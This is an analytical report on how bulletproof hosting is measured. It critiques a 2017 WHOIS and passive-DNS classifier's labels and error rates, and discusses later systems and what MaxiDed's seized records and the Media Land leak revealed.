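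Both blocks pass the filter. They have the same size and AS reputation, and their look-up counts are close. They differ most clearly in rows 6, 8, 9 and 11, where Northpier's host names last five days and its addresses last six, while the designer's host names and addresses last for months.

Neither column contains direct evidence of crime. A company that gives each customer a temporary host name for testing software could produce much the same numbers as Northpier. If Northpier hosted only a few long-running sites for pirated films, its numbers would look like the designer's.

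### Where the labels came from

The classifier learns which combinations of numbers are suspicious from blocks that someone has already judged. The malicious examples came from two Spamhaus sources. The hand-compiled Edrop list supplied only 15 blocks that passed the filter. The other 876 came from ROKSO, Spamhaus's register of known spam operations, which records the address ranges each operation uses.

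ROKSO listed 110 spam operations at the time, and the researchers identified ten of them as bulletproof hosts. ROKSO supplied 98% of the malicious examples, so the classifier probably learned mostly what spammers' blocks look like. Many of the most expensive customers of bulletproof hosts run phishing sites and botnet control servers, which may behave differently.

The team also bought or tested services from 14 bulletproof hosts for a total of $1,155. This gave them 37 addresses in 21 sub-allocations, which they kept out of training. One address at a bulletproof host does not prove that the rest of its block is bad, and in one case the surrounding block belonged to Amazon.

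Clean examples were harder to find because almost every hosting company has had an abusive customer. The researchers searched WHOIS for the blocks of top hosting companies and checked those companies against Spamhaus's reputation database. They labelled a block "clean" if its company had no record there and "clean but noisy" if the company had one. They made two training sets, both with the same 891 malicious blocks.

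| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious blocks | 891 | 891 |
| Clean blocks | 179 | 67 |
| Clean but noisy blocks | 0 | 751 |
| Blocks flagged in the records of 12 July 2016 | 40,000 | 20,000 |

Set A has more reliable clean labels, but it contains five malicious blocks for every clean one, so a classifier trained on it readily flags blocks as malicious. Set B is balanced, and its noisy examples train the classifier to allow for some bad customers on a legitimate host. The researchers chose Set B because it produced fewer false alarms, accepting that it would miss more malicious blocks.

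The number of flagged blocks fell by half even though the features, the malicious examples and the scored blocks stayed the same. Any estimate of how much bulletproof hosting the classifier found therefore depends heavily on what the team labeled clean.

Neither the clean set nor the bad set had a category for honest small resellers. The clean blocks belonged to leading hosting companies and the bad ones mostly to known spam operations, so the holders also differed in size, age and type of business. An honest reseller who started last year resembles the spam operations in some of these respects.

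### How the forest decides

Alrwais and colleagues compared two learning methods. A support vector machine finds the single boundary that best separates malicious examples from clean ones. A random forest combines many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the features.

One tree might first test whether more than 20 host names arrive or leave each day. For Northpier the answer is yes, so the tree might next test whether the average address stays up for less than a tenth of the block's age. It does, so this tree votes "malicious". The web designer's block would go down another branch at the first test. The program chooses the tests and cut-off values itself by trying many and keeping those that best separate the labelled blocks.

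A single tree easily learns chance patterns in its training data. If every clean example happened to have more than 16 addresses, the tree might treat all smaller blocks as malicious. A random forest reduces this risk by training each tree on a different random sample and considering only a few random features for each question. The trees then make different errors, many of which cancel out in the vote. The researchers used 100 trees. If 83 of them vote "malicious" for Northpier and 12 for the web designer, a majority rule flags only Northpier.

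A forest suits this problem because a feature can mean different things in different blocks. Using all eight addresses of a /29 is normal for a small company, but using all 256 addresses of a new /24 within a week is unusual. A tree can split blocks by size first and then apply a different cut-off to each group. The forest outperformed the support vector machine on the balanced Set B, where it caught 98% of the malicious examples in the team's own tests. However, a vote of 100 trees is harder to explain than a rule, so a provider that asked why its customer's block was flagged would not get a simple answer.

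### What the scan found

Across the 25 sets of records, the classifier flagged about 39,000 different blocks, averaging 20,000 per set, or about 10% of those it scored. It flagged 17,000 of the blocks in the first set of records and the others after an average delay of 130 days, because it needs a history of DNS activity to detect a block.

The flagged blocks were in 3,200 ASes, none of which scored badly enough on BGP Ranking to count as bulletproof. Just 50 of these ASes held more than half the flagged blocks. The table shows six of the top 15.

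| Network | Flagged blocks | Share of the network's blocks | Owners of flagged blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Tech | 2,835 | 51% | 908 |
| YUNM | 1,771 | 50% | 1,757 |
| AT&T | 785 | 0.06% | 774 |
| TOT (Thailand) | 687 | 71% | 2 |
| VPS Quan | 413 | 38% | 382 |
| OVH | 286 | 0.42% | 157 |

AT&T had more flagged blocks than VPS Quan, but they made up a tiny fraction of AT&T's network, so the flagged share is a better reason to question a provider than the count. Peg Tech had the most flagged blocks, and the researchers also found many online reports of ignored complaints. The result for TOT, an internet provider, is harder to interpret because only two owners held its 687 flagged blocks. The classifier may have picked up how TOT runs its own network rather than hundreds of bad tenants.

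The scan did not identify resellers. About 71.5% of the flagged blocks had their own owner in WHOIS, almost the same share as among all sub-allocations. These blocks had 19,000 owners, about half of them private customers recorded only by name. The researchers visited the websites of the 15 owners with the most flagged blocks. Three looked like resellers, three did not, and the researchers reached no verdict on the other nine. An investigator looking for bulletproof resellers would have to check such a list of owners by hand.

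The team also checked the 260 million host names on the flagged blocks against a commercial blocklist and found 115,000 of them, or 0.04%. Of the listed names, 46% belonged to botnet control servers and 38% to spyware. Most of the host names lasted only a day, so a blocklist would easily miss them. But the low figure means that the evidence against most of the flagged blocks is their resemblance to the labelled examples.

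### Measuring how fast providers recycle blocks

Some providers kept registering blocks for customers and deleting them again. Alrwais and colleagues suspected that the more complicit ones did so to clean up the reputation of their addresses, by taking a blocklisted range from one customer and giving it to a legitimate one. To measure this, they calculated a recycling rate for each AS in each set of records:

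recycling rate = (blocks added + blocks dropped) ÷ total number of blocks

A provider's overall rate is the average over all 25 sets. A provider with 1,000 blocks that adds 15 and drops 20 in ten days has a rate of 35 ÷ 1,000, or 3.5%. ColoCrossing's average was also 3.5%, or about 245 additions and deletions every ten days across its roughly 7,000 blocks.

IST-AS, a data centre network, had the highest rate, 19.7%, and its dropped blocks had lasted 45 days on average. The classifier's average delay is 130 days, so a block that disappears after 45 days will usually be gone before the classifier has enough evidence. ColoCrossing's dropped blocks lasted 200 days, which leaves little time to act on a warning. The classifier flagged only 44 of its blocks, which the researchers attributed to recycling. That explanation is plausible, but they had no independent count of how many of ColoCrossing's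 blocks were bad.

A low recycling rate doesn't mean a provider is honest either. Peg Tech and VPS Quan both had a rate of zero because they left bad tenants in place, which made them easy for the classifier to find.

The formula was meant to allow for legitimate growth but does so poorly. A provider that adds 50 blocks to its 1,000 and drops none gets a rate of 5%, the same as one that drops 25 and adds 25. Dividing by the total corrects only for the provider's size. Small providers can also reach high rates with few changes. IST-AS had only about 80 blocks, so roughly 16 changes every ten days were enough to put it at the top. An analyst could separate the cases by counting how often the same range reappears under a new tenant and checking whether it was on a blocklist when the previous tenant left.

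### Successors since 2017

There is no known classifier from 2025 or 2026 that scores registered sub-allocations across the internet. Alrwais and colleagues planned a faster version of their classifier that would rely more on WHOIS and less on passive DNS, and might assess a block on the day it was registered, but no published version is known.

The closest successor is BlockFinder, a 2024 system that Liu, Sun and colleagues designed for providers whose WHOIS records are missing or out of date (*Beneath the Facade of IP Leasing*). It infers blocks from what neighbouring addresses host, not from registered boundaries. If the same websites move back and forth between two adjacent addresses, those addresses probably have the same tenant.

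BlockFinder gives each pair of addresses a value that is positive if their services are similar, negative if they differ, and zero if too little is known about either address. A possible block's score is the sum of its pair values divided by its number of addresses. The program then divides the address space into the blocks with the highest total score.

Suppose the first two of four consecutive addresses have a similarity of 0.9 and the last two have a similarity of 0.8, while each of the four pairs that span the middle gets a penalty of −0.5. As one block, the addresses score (0.9 + 0.8 − 2.0) ÷ 4, or −0.075. As two blocks, they score 0.9 ÷ 2 + 0.8 ÷ 2, or 0.85, so the program puts a boundary in the middle.

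In a test on 122 /24s, this method produced 968 blocks. About 87% of the reference blocks, which came from a public collection of blocklists, lay inside an inferred block, but only 1.9% matched one exactly. Liu and colleagues attribute the low rate of exact matches to gaps in the reference data. Inferred blocks that were too large would produce the same result, and would lead to innocent customers being flagged along with a bad one.

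To classify the blocks, BlockFinder builds a graph that links each block to its servers, the domains on them and the client computers that connect to them. A neural network then learns from each block's properties and the pattern of links around it. The researchers trained and tested it on 300 malicious and 100 benign blocks, fewer than in either of the 2017 sets. The graph also includes the number and length of connections between clients and servers. Most outsiders cannot see that traffic, so fewer people can use BlockFinder than a system based on WHOIS and passive DNS.

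Liu and colleagues ran BlockFinder on about 300,000 addresses at the hosting provider M247 and classified 1,101 of 4,672 blocks as malicious. The average malicious block had about 32 addresses, and nearly half of these blocks had only 40% of their addresses in use. The researchers suggested that operators keep spare addresses so that they can move a service when its address is blocklisted. The 2017 system instead treated a full block as a warning sign. Nobody has verified the M247 results, and the two studies may have measured use differently. But idle addresses cost little, and a classifier that treats full blocks as suspicious could miss operators who have learned to keep some addresses unused.

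Other recent work covers parts of the problem. *Uncovering IP Address Hosting Types Behind Malicious Websites* (2021) also trains a random forest on passive DNS and WHOIS data, but uses it to predict whether a single IP address belongs to a hosting company and whether the company's customers share the server. The leasing studies by Du and colleagues and Degen and colleagues measure how much abuse occurs on leased prefixes, but don't classify individual prefixes as malicious.

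In *A Bulletproof Business* (September 2026), Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric studied the sellers' advertising. They trained a classifier on 261 hand-labelled Telegram messages and ran it on 1.1 million messages from 167 criminal communities. The classifier marked 207,244 messages as offers of hosting, proxies, mail systems or similar services, and about 38% of these claimed to be bulletproof. Half of the offers appeared in one community. To connect an advert to a block, an investigator would still have to get an address from the seller, as Alrwais and colleagues did with their test servers and purchases.

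## How accurate is the classifier?

The classifier that Alrwais and colleagues built is nearly perfect at telling known spam operations from leading hosting companies. It does much worse on less obvious blocks, which are the ones an investigator needs help with. All of its results come from 2015 and 2016 data.

### The headline result

The researchers tested the classifier by fivefold cross-validation. They divided their labelled blocks into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every part. On Set B, the balanced training set, the random forest had a recall of 98%, a false positive rate of 1.6% and a false discovery rate of 1.5%.

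The forest found about 873 of the 891 malicious blocks and wrongly flagged about 13 of the 818 clean ones. On Set A, which had only 179 clean blocks, recall was 96% and the false positive rate was 11.7%, or about 21 blocks.

Cross-validation shows that the model did more than memorise individual blocks, but the blocks used for training and testing may still have been closely related. Nearly all the malicious blocks came from 110 spam operations, about eight each on average. If an operation's blocks were split between the training and test sets, the model could have classified the test blocks correctly by recognising that operation's habits. Alrwais and colleagues do not say whether they kept each operation's blocks in the same set.

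All blocks in an autonomous system (AS) share a reputation score. The score has many decimal places, so a decision tree could in principle use it as another shortcut, to identify a provider that was in the training data.

### Why clear cases flatter a classifier

Alrwais and colleagues acknowledged that their labels might be "biased towards the extremes", because extreme blocks are the easiest to investigate and label correctly. A test on such blocks leaves out the cases most likely to confuse the model.

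Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, measured it with blood samples from 856 residents of a German county. They compared several Covid-19 antibody tests with a laboratory measurement of whether each sample neutralised the virus. When they excluded the 241 people with borderline measurements, the recall of the four main tests rose by between 2 and almost 10 percentage points.

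The malicious and clean examples can also differ in ways unrelated to crime. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with two detectors of malicious Android apps. They tested the detectors first with harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores, then with both kinds from Google's store. One detector's recall fell from 96% to 85%, and the other's from 88% to 73%. A Google web address was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the model had partly learned to recognise the store.

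The bulletproof hosting classifier has a similar weakness. It could score well by learning to recognize large, established hosts, which would not help it classify small, honest resellers.

These faults are common in the field. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that unrepresentative data was at least partly a problem in 90% of them.

### Harder tests

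The researchers also tested their models on blocks they had kept out of training. The table shows the share of each group that the models flagged. Higher is better in the first two rows and worse in the other three.

| Group of blocks | Number | Set B model | Set A model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached by buying or testing bulletproof hosting | 21 | 33.3% | 66.6% |
| Archived Spamhaus listings | 862 | 55% | 53% |
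| Clean blocks of other top-500 hosts | 112 | 42.9% | Used in training |
| Clean but noisy blocks of those hosts | 43 | 2.4% | 23.9% |
| Blocks that hosted popular websites | 2,238 | 4.5% | 16% |

The purchases are closest to what the classifier is supposed to find, but the Set B model, which the team used for its internet-wide scan, flagged only 7 of the 21 blocks. The model may have been right not to flag some of the other 14, because the researchers usually knew of just one bad address in a block. But for the true recall to be 98%, nearly all 14 would have to be harmless. Even with such a small sample, the 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 57% is far below the headline figure.

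The Set A model flagged 14 of the 21 purchased blocks, but it also flagged 20% of all the blocks it scored, compared with 10% for the Set B model. Both models flagged purchased blocks about 3.3 times as often as blocks in general. On this small sample, the Set A model gained recall by flagging more blocks overall and was no better than the Set B model at telling bad blocks from good ones.

The archived listings are weaker evidence against the headline result. Spamhaus archives a listing when the spam operation no longer uses the range, so some of these blocks may already have had legitimate tenants. The headline error rates would produce the observed 55% if about 45% of the archived blocks were harmless, which is possible.

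The worst result on clean blocks came from the Set B model, which wrongly flagged 48 of 112, all of them at the cloud provider LanLogic. LanLogic had registered these blocks in 1997, and the researchers argued that blocks with so many customers over the years were bound to have hosted some abuse. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because clean blocks in the training data were on average much older than malicious ones, so their age should have counted in their favour.

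Whatever their cause, the errors were clustered. Blocks at the same provider share an AS score, and often a registration date and a way of assigning addresses, so a model that misclassifies one block may misclassify dozens. The 43% error rate is therefore a poor estimate for providers in general, but the 1.6% rate from cross-validation may be equally unreliable if it depends on which providers were in the sample.

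In a larger test using popular websites, the model flagged about 100 of 2,238 blocks. Alrwais and colleagues argued that these were not necessarily mistakes, because on average 1% of the host names and 3% of the addresses in the flagged blocks were on blocklists. But a busy host normally has a few bad addresses, so their presence does not show that a bulletproof operator controls the block.

### Checking flagged blocks by hand

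The team also investigated a random sample of 20 flagged blocks and judged one to be a false positive. That suggests a false discovery rate of 5%, but with so few blocks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%.

When Alrwais and colleagues could not decide whether a sampled block was a false positive, they replaced it with another, and they do not report how often they did this. Arp and colleagues warn against removing uncertain cases from test data, because the remaining cases are easier than the ones the system will face in use. If Alrwais and colleagues replaced ten blocks, the error rate could be anywhere from 1 in 30 (3%) to 11 in 30 (37%).

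They also counted a detection as correct if they had strong evidence that the block had hosted abusive content or contained hacked machines, which is a broader standard than bulletproof hosting. They tried to choose features that would not pick up hacked networks, but found a few flagged blocks where attackers had controlled many of the machines for a long time. These blocks need attention, although their tenants are victims. The one error in 20 therefore covers only flagged blocks without strong evidence of either problem, and the share run by bulletproof hosts could be much lower than 19 in 20.

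The researchers then looked for likely mistakes among the flagged blocks. They counted 2,612 that belonged to universities or to Akamai, a large content delivery company, were registered before 2000, or had only one domain. They calculated that even if all were errors, the false discovery rate would be 4%. That figure is hard to reproduce, since 2,612 is 13% of the 20,000 blocks that the Set B model flagged in July 2016, and 6.7% of the 39,000 it flagged over the whole study. The count also leaves out new, honest resellers, which the classifier seems particularly likely to mistake for criminals.

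### What the error rates mean in a full scan

Slightly more than half the blocks in Set B were malicious, which helped keep the false discovery rate at 1.5%. Harmless blocks are far more common in a scan of the internet, so they produce more false alarms. The table applies the headline recall and false positive rate to the 192,000 blocks that the classifier scored at a time.

| | If 10% of blocks are bad | If 1% of blocks are bad |
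|---|---|---|
| Bad blocks | 19,200 | 1,920 |
| Bad blocks flagged (98%) | 18,816 | 1,882 |
| Harmless blocks flagged (1.6%) | 2,765 | 3,041 |
| Precision | 87% | 38% |

The scan itself offers a clue to the true share. If only 1% of blocks were bad, the headline error rates would lead the model to flag about 2.6% of blocks, but it flagged 10%. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the standard correction. The flagged blocks consist of the bad ones that the model catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

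flagged share = recall × bad share + false positive rate × (1 − bad share)

Solving for the bad share gives

bad share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

With the headline figures, the estimated share of bad blocks is (0.10 − 0.016) ÷ (0.98 − 0.016), or about 8.7%. That would be roughly 16,700 of the 192,000 blocks, and about 85% of the flagged blocks would be correct detections.

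As Edwards and colleagues stress, the correction works only if the error rates from the test also apply to the new population. The harder tests are a good reason to doubt that they do. The next table shows the correction with other error rates, keeping the flagged share at 10%.

| Recall | False positive rate | Implied bad share | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 85% |
| 55% | 1.6% | 15.7% | 87% |
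| 55% | 4.5% | 10.9% | 60% |
| 33% | 4.5% | 19.1% | 64% |
| 98% | 9% | 1.1% | 11% |

The 55% recall comes from the archived listings, the 33% from the purchases, and the 4.5% false positive rate from the popular websites. The 9% in the last row is hypothetical and shows how quickly precision can fall. LanLogic's 43% cannot apply to blocks in general, because the model would then have flagged far more than 10% of them.

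Precision in this table depends mostly on the false positive rate. Lower recall means the scan missed more bad blocks, but hardly changes how far an investigator can trust the flagged ones. The most important unknown is therefore how often the model flags ordinary small tenants, which none of the tests measured.

Even a representative test needs many harmless examples. Edwards and colleagues give an example in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant women in East Africa tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could have been close to zero or several times higher. Much of the uncertainty arose because the false positive rate came from only 32 uninfected people. Set B had 818 clean blocks, but the LanLogic result suggests that the number of independent providers matters more than the number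 of blocks.

All these recall figures cover only the 2.3% of sub-allocations that passed the classifier's filter, so recall for all bulletproof hosting must be lower if the rest contained any. Alrwais and colleagues said they could not measure overall recall without investigating many unflagged blocks by hand.

### Detection that comes too late

The classifier has enough evidence about a block an average of 130 days after it is registered, which is longer than many blocks last. Across all ASes, the blocks that providers deleted during the study had lasted 120 days on average. If Northpier, the invented reseller, registered a block on 1 January and matched both averages, the provider would delete the block on 1 May and the classifier would not have enough evidence until 11 May.

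These two averages aren't enough to work out how many malicious blocks were deleted before the classifier flagged them. The 120-day average covers deleted blocks of every kind, most of which may have been harmless, and many other blocks lasted for years. But the 130-day average is probably too optimistic, because it includes only blocks that the classifier eventually flagged. It would leave out a malicious block that disappeared after six weeks without being flagged.

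The model also had information that it would not have in daily use. The team took most of its malicious labels from Spamhaus in July 2016, then ran the trained model on records going back to December 2015, when an investigator would not have had those labels. Arp and colleagues call this temporal snooping and warn that it makes security systems look better than they are.

The researchers' main example of turnover preventing detection is ColoCrossing, where the classifier flagged only 44 of about 7,000 blocks (0.6%). But the blocks that ColoCrossing deleted had lasted, on average, 70 days longer than the classifier's usual detection delay, so turnover alone should not have hidden all of them. Many of its blocks may also have failed the filter or been harmless.

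The low count doesn't prove evasion either. OVH had a similar flagged share, 0.42%, with less turnover. Alrwais and colleagues said in a footnote that they could not tell whether ColoCrossing's turnover was benign or a deliberate attempt to avoid detection. A company that rents servers by the month and moves address space between subsidiaries would create and delete many records even if it had no wish to protect criminals.

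Slow detection matters less for operators who don't move. Of the 17,000 blocks the classifier flagged in the first set of records, providers later deleted only 738, and those had existed for an average of 1,500 days. The classifier may therefore be better at finding long-neglected blocks than at finding the fast-moving resellers it was designed to catch.

### How good is the researchers' defence?

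Alrwais and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits and gave two main reasons to trust the results. They had chosen features that would be costly for an operator to evade, and the flagged blocks showed several signs of abuse that the classifier had not used.

Features that are expensive to evade help only against operators who try to avoid detection. They do not make the labels more representative or keep an honest company with high turnover from being flagged by mistake. The researchers did not test how much an operator could change before the classifier failed, and they acknowledged that robustness was hard to evaluate. They said an operator could escape detection by abandoning address blocks quickly, though this would cost more, and that the method would not work against a provider that colluded with its reseller.

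The other signs of badness are more relevant to accuracy, but some are less independent of the classifier than they seem. The team looked up 570 million host names from the flagged and labelled blocks and found a much larger share of dead or parked names in the flagged blocks than in the clean ones. But the classifier selects blocks partly because their host names are short-lived, so many of those names would be dead later even if every tenant were honest. Another sign was a large number of host names under very few domains, which the team attributed to features that indirectly capture this pattern.

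Blocklists are a better check because the classifier does not count the blocklisted addresses or domains within a block. A larger share of addresses and domains were blocklisted on flagged blocks than on clean ones, which supports the claim that the classifier found real abuse. However, many flagged blocks had no listings, so this evidence covers only some of them.

The researchers also checked which blocks had disappeared from WHOIS by the time of their latest records. Of the labelled malicious blocks, 78% had disappeared, compared with 5.5% of the flagged blocks and 3.3% of the clean ones. One hosting company accounted for most of the clean removals, and without it the clean figure was 0.76%. The flagged blocks disappeared more often than the clean ones, but their removal rate was much closer to that of the clean blocks than to that of the malicious ones.

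That comparison may make the classifier look less accurate than it is. Spamhaus had publicly listed the malicious examples, which gave their providers a reason to remove them, while nobody had published a list of the flagged blocks. Even so, if most of the 20,000 flagged blocks belonged to operators who move every few months, more than 5.5% should have disappeared.

Together, the checks make it likely that the classifier found many abused blocks that AS scores and blocklists had missed. They do not establish that it would detect 98% of bulletproof blocks, or that 98.5% of its detections were correct. The team also did not compare it with a simple rule, such as flagging young blocks with a high turnover of host names, so it is unclear how much the random forest added.

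The 2016 results may also be a poor guide to current accuracy. Address leasing has grown since then, and RIPE NCC now lets providers cover many customers with a single record. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019), which Alrwais co-wrote, already described the method as "much less effective" against the bulletproof host MaxiDed, because most of the sampled servers were not in any visible sub-allocation.

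## What did seized records show that outside measurement had missed?

MaxiDed's seized records show that the bulletproof host's servers were scattered individually among the ordinary customers of hundreds of hosting companies, where outsiders could hardly have mapped them. MaxiDed, a company in Dominica, began as a small ordinary host and started selling servers for abuse in 2011. In May 2018 Dutch and Thai police seized its systems and arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator. Dutch investigators got the back-office software running again and gave Noroozian and colleagues access for the study *Platforms in Everything*.

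The records ran from January 2011 to May 2018. They included 56,113 server packages that MaxiDed had offered, 14,702 server orders, 26,562 support tickets, and the payments. They also linked each rented server's address to the customer who used it and the merchant who supplied it.

### Could the records be trusted?

A criminal business has reasons to falsify its own books, so the researchers compared the database with outside evidence. The best check was a wiretap that had run on the back-office server for more than two years before the raid, and the intercepted data agreed with the seized data. The Internet Archive had also saved copies of MaxiDed's shop between 2015 and 2018, and every package number in them was in the database. For more than 50 packages, the recorded purchase price matched what the upstream provider was charging.

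The payment check was weaker. Dutch police had obtained ten days of transactions for one account at WebMoney, an online payment service. The database showed 31 WebMoney payments in that period, but the researchers could match only 17 of them to the account's transactions. They do not explain the other 14, which may have gone through different accounts.

About 2.9% of the server orders referred to packages missing from the database, and the order records have a 76-day gap in 2011. Most of these faults date from 2011 and 2012, when the business was small, so they should have little effect on the findings about where its servers were.

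### A shop for other companies' servers

MaxiDed had no autonomous system (AS) or address blocks of its own. It ran an online shop where 14 outside merchants listed servers belonging to ordinary hosting companies.

A merchant typically copied an offer from a provider's retail or auction site, raised the price, and ticked which of 12 kinds of abuse the buyer could commit. The customer saw the offer under MaxiDed's name, did not know a merchant was involved, and paid in advance. MaxiDed kept a 20% fee. The merchant then bought the server from the provider, which assigned it an address.

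Some merchants had reseller agreements that gave them discounts, but most apparently did not. Those without agreements were still resellers in practice, but the provider recorded them only as retail customers.

The support tickets show that MaxiDed's staff knew about the abuse. One customer told MaxiDed that a server had been running a botnet controller and attack software, and asked for a fresh installation. The staff reinstalled the server. Another customer complained about a suspended server and got a bill for a $300 "abuse fee" to switch it back on. Before the raid, one of the researchers asked in a live chat about hosting malware, spam and botnet servers. MaxiDed's staff replied that they allowed it but did not mention it on the public list.

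The service was cheap. Physical servers cost a median of $146 a month with abuse allowed and $95 without, while virtual servers cost $35 and $25 respectively. Prices were low partly because customers carried the risk, getting no refund if the provider shut a server down early. Noroozian and colleagues therefore thought "bulletproof" a poor description and suggested "agile abuse enabler" instead.

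MaxiDed took in about $3.4 million over seven years and kept roughly $280,000 before paying for staff and offices. Its operators made about $4.4 million from DepFile, a file-sharing service that they ran on servers from the marketplace and that became a major hub for child sexual abuse material. The researchers argued that MaxiDed's margins were so thin that even a small rise in costs could threaten the business.

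### How many servers had a visible tenant?

Alrwais and colleagues' classifier depends on providers recording their resellers in WHOIS. Noroozian and colleagues used MaxiDed's records to test that assumption. They took the five merchants that accounted for 94% of the sales of abuse-permitting servers and used historical registration data to identify each server's upstream provider. Fifty-seven providers had hosted 80% of these servers.

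The researchers picked 22 of the 57 companies, choosing reputable ones that seemed more likely than the rest to record their customers. They drew ten servers at random from each and read the WHOIS entries by hand. Only 24% of the 220 servers, or about 53, were in a block registered to a customer of the provider. None of the entries named MaxiDed. Even the registered customers may not have been the merchants, because a merchant could have bought the server from an honest reseller.

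The other 167 or so servers had no visible tenant, so an outsider would have blamed the provider for any abuse on them.

The figure is less precise than a sample of 220 suggests, because a provider that records one customer probably records others. If the servers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 18% to 30%. If each provider recorded either all its customers or none, the sample would effectively be 22 companies, and the interval would be about 6% to 42%. Even at 42%, most of the servers would have been hidden.

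Choosing reputable providers probably raised the figure. The paper does not specify whether the researchers read current entries or those from the time of each rental. Reading current entries would have lowered the figure, because providers delete many entries when a customer leaves.

Clients managed only about 35% of the blocklisted addresses in the 2016 study, which is a fairer comparison with 24% than the 80.3% that were in sub-allocations, so the results conflict less than they seem to. The two groups of addresses also differed because blocklists contain many hacked machines, some at businesses with their own registered blocks, while MaxiDed's customers had rented their servers, most of which never reached a blocklist.

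### What this means for the classifier

Noroozian and colleagues did not run the classifier on MaxiDed's servers, so their study does not measure its recall. The 24% is closer to an upper limit on the share of sampled servers that the classifier could have traced to a tenant. The actual share would probably have been lower, because a registered block still had to pass the filter for host names and active addresses, and one bad server in an honest reseller's block might not have changed the block's behaviour enough to stand out.

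The classifier's average delay of 130 days was also a problem, because customers typically paid for only 31 to 92 days at once, depending on the kind of abuse. If a provider registered a block for a single rental, the block could easily disappear before the classifier detected it. A block that passed from one customer to the next would last longer.

The ceiling applies to finding the tenant, not to finding abuse. The classifier also scores blocks that providers have registered for their own rental servers, and some of MaxiDed's servers may have been in these. If the classifier had flagged one of those blocks, it would have found real abuse, but an investigator would have known only the provider and not which of its customers to look at.

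The MaxiDed result shows that a large operator could work mostly without sub-allocated blocks, but it does not show that all operators did. The addresses that Alrwais and colleagues got from other bulletproof hosts were in sub-allocations.

### Concentrated on the inside, scattered on the outside

The records showed a fairly concentrated business. Two merchants offered 89% of the abuse-permitting packages and made about 70% of the sales. (The paper's closing discussion gives their share of sales as 94%, but that appears to be the combined share of five merchants.) The merchants used 394 upstream providers, 15 of which hosted half of the abuse-permitting servers sold. The 337 smallest providers hosted about five such servers each over seven years.

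An investigator with the database could see that MaxiDed's sales were concentrated in 15 providers and go straight to them. Outsiders could measure only each provider's network, not MaxiDed's sales across providers. At its peak, MaxiDed had 1,620 active servers, including those sold for lawful use. If the top 15 providers hosted half of them at that time, they averaged about 54 each. In the earlier example of a provider with 100,000 addresses, 200 of them abusive, another 54 would raise the abusive share from 0.20% to about 0.25%.

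The servers also had little in common that an outsider could detect. A reseller's /29 contains eight adjacent addresses, but a merchant who bought servers one at a time at retail had no reason to get adjacent ones. Customers ran different software and websites on the servers, so a shared fingerprint was unlikely. When a provider closed one server, only that server's customer moved. The graph that Alrwais and colleagues built would probably have missed such a move, because one customer's domains would rarely reach the graph's 50% threshold.

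Even a correct list of the 15 providers might not have stopped the trade for long. The two leading merchants shared only five of them, which suggests that none was essential. Customers also bought only about a fifth of the abuse-permitting packages on offer, which left plenty of spare supply.

### Blocklists caught little of it

The researchers compared the addresses and domains of MaxiDed's customers with six abuse lists, though not every list was available for every year. The table shows how many appeared on whichever list included the most.

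| Year | Addresses in use | On the best list | Registered domains | On the best list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 985 | 85 (8.6%) | 3,378 | 201 (6.0%) |
| 2017 | 906 | 40 (4.4%) | 3,573 | 696 (19.5%) |
| 2018, until the raid | 145 | 20 (13.8%) | 280 | 22 (7.9%) |

Combining the lists would not have helped much. Together they included at most 13% of the addresses in 2016 and 8% in 2017, even assuming that no address was on more than one list. The 696 domains from 2017 came from Spamhaus's domain blocklist and corresponded to only 40 addresses, so many of the domains probably shared a server.

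Noroozian and colleagues found this coverage disappointing, but it was low partly because the lists cover phishing, malware, spam and botnet control. Many of MaxiDed's customers instead hosted pirated films or adult content, or ran private relay services, and about a third of all customers never bought an abuse-permitting package. The lists may therefore have caught a larger share of the abuse they were designed to detect. For finding the host, though, the raw number of listed addresses matters, and in 2017 the best list offered 40.

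### Most servers ran to the end of the lease

Upstream providers were the other possible source of warning, because they received the complaints. The next table groups the servers by the riskiest activity each server's package allowed.

| Riskiest activity allowed | Median payment period | Shut down early | Median days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | 91 days | 15.7% | 10 |
| File sharing, streaming, adult content | 92 days | 18.2% | 23 |
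| Relays and dedicated file-sharing servers | 90 days | 23.0% | 28 |
| Link spam, gambling, pharmacies | 61 days | 19.6% | 13 |
| Scanning other networks | 46 days | 15.4% | 3 |
| Sending traffic with forged addresses | 31 days | 19.2% | 6 |

In each group, providers shut down at most 23% of the servers early. They closed about the same share in the forged-traffic group as in the file-sharing group, but the forged-traffic customers had typically paid for only a third as many days, so their risk of losing a server per day of use was roughly three times as high. The low rates therefore do not mean that providers tolerated all abuse equally. The forged-traffic customers managed their higher risk by paying for short periods.

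The first row shows that providers shut down the servers MaxiDed sold for lawful use almost as often as its bulletproof ones, because customers abused those too. This makes it hard to recognise a bulletproof host by its shutdowns.

### The Media Land leak

When police closed MaxiDed, it was offering 2,921 packages that permitted abuse, while five hosts from the earlier study that still seemed to be operating advertised between 3 and 55 each. These figures count offers rather than rentals, and a merchant could list thousands of servers that nobody bought. Even so, MaxiDed was clearly not an average host, and later inside evidence shows that others were organised differently.

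In March 2025 somebody published a database from Media Land, a Russian company that had sold bulletproof hosting for more than a decade. *Hackers leak data from major bulletproof hosting provider* (Cimpanu, 2025) reported that the files included data up to February 2025 and listed who had bought servers and how they had paid. The files confirmed that the company had hosted botnet controllers, phishing kits and the sites where ransomware gangs publish stolen data.

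The leak mainly added information about Media Land's customers and payments. Krebs on Security (2019) had already identified the company as the business of the forum seller yalishanda, and had used a passport scan sent to a payment company to name the man behind it as Alexander Volosovik.

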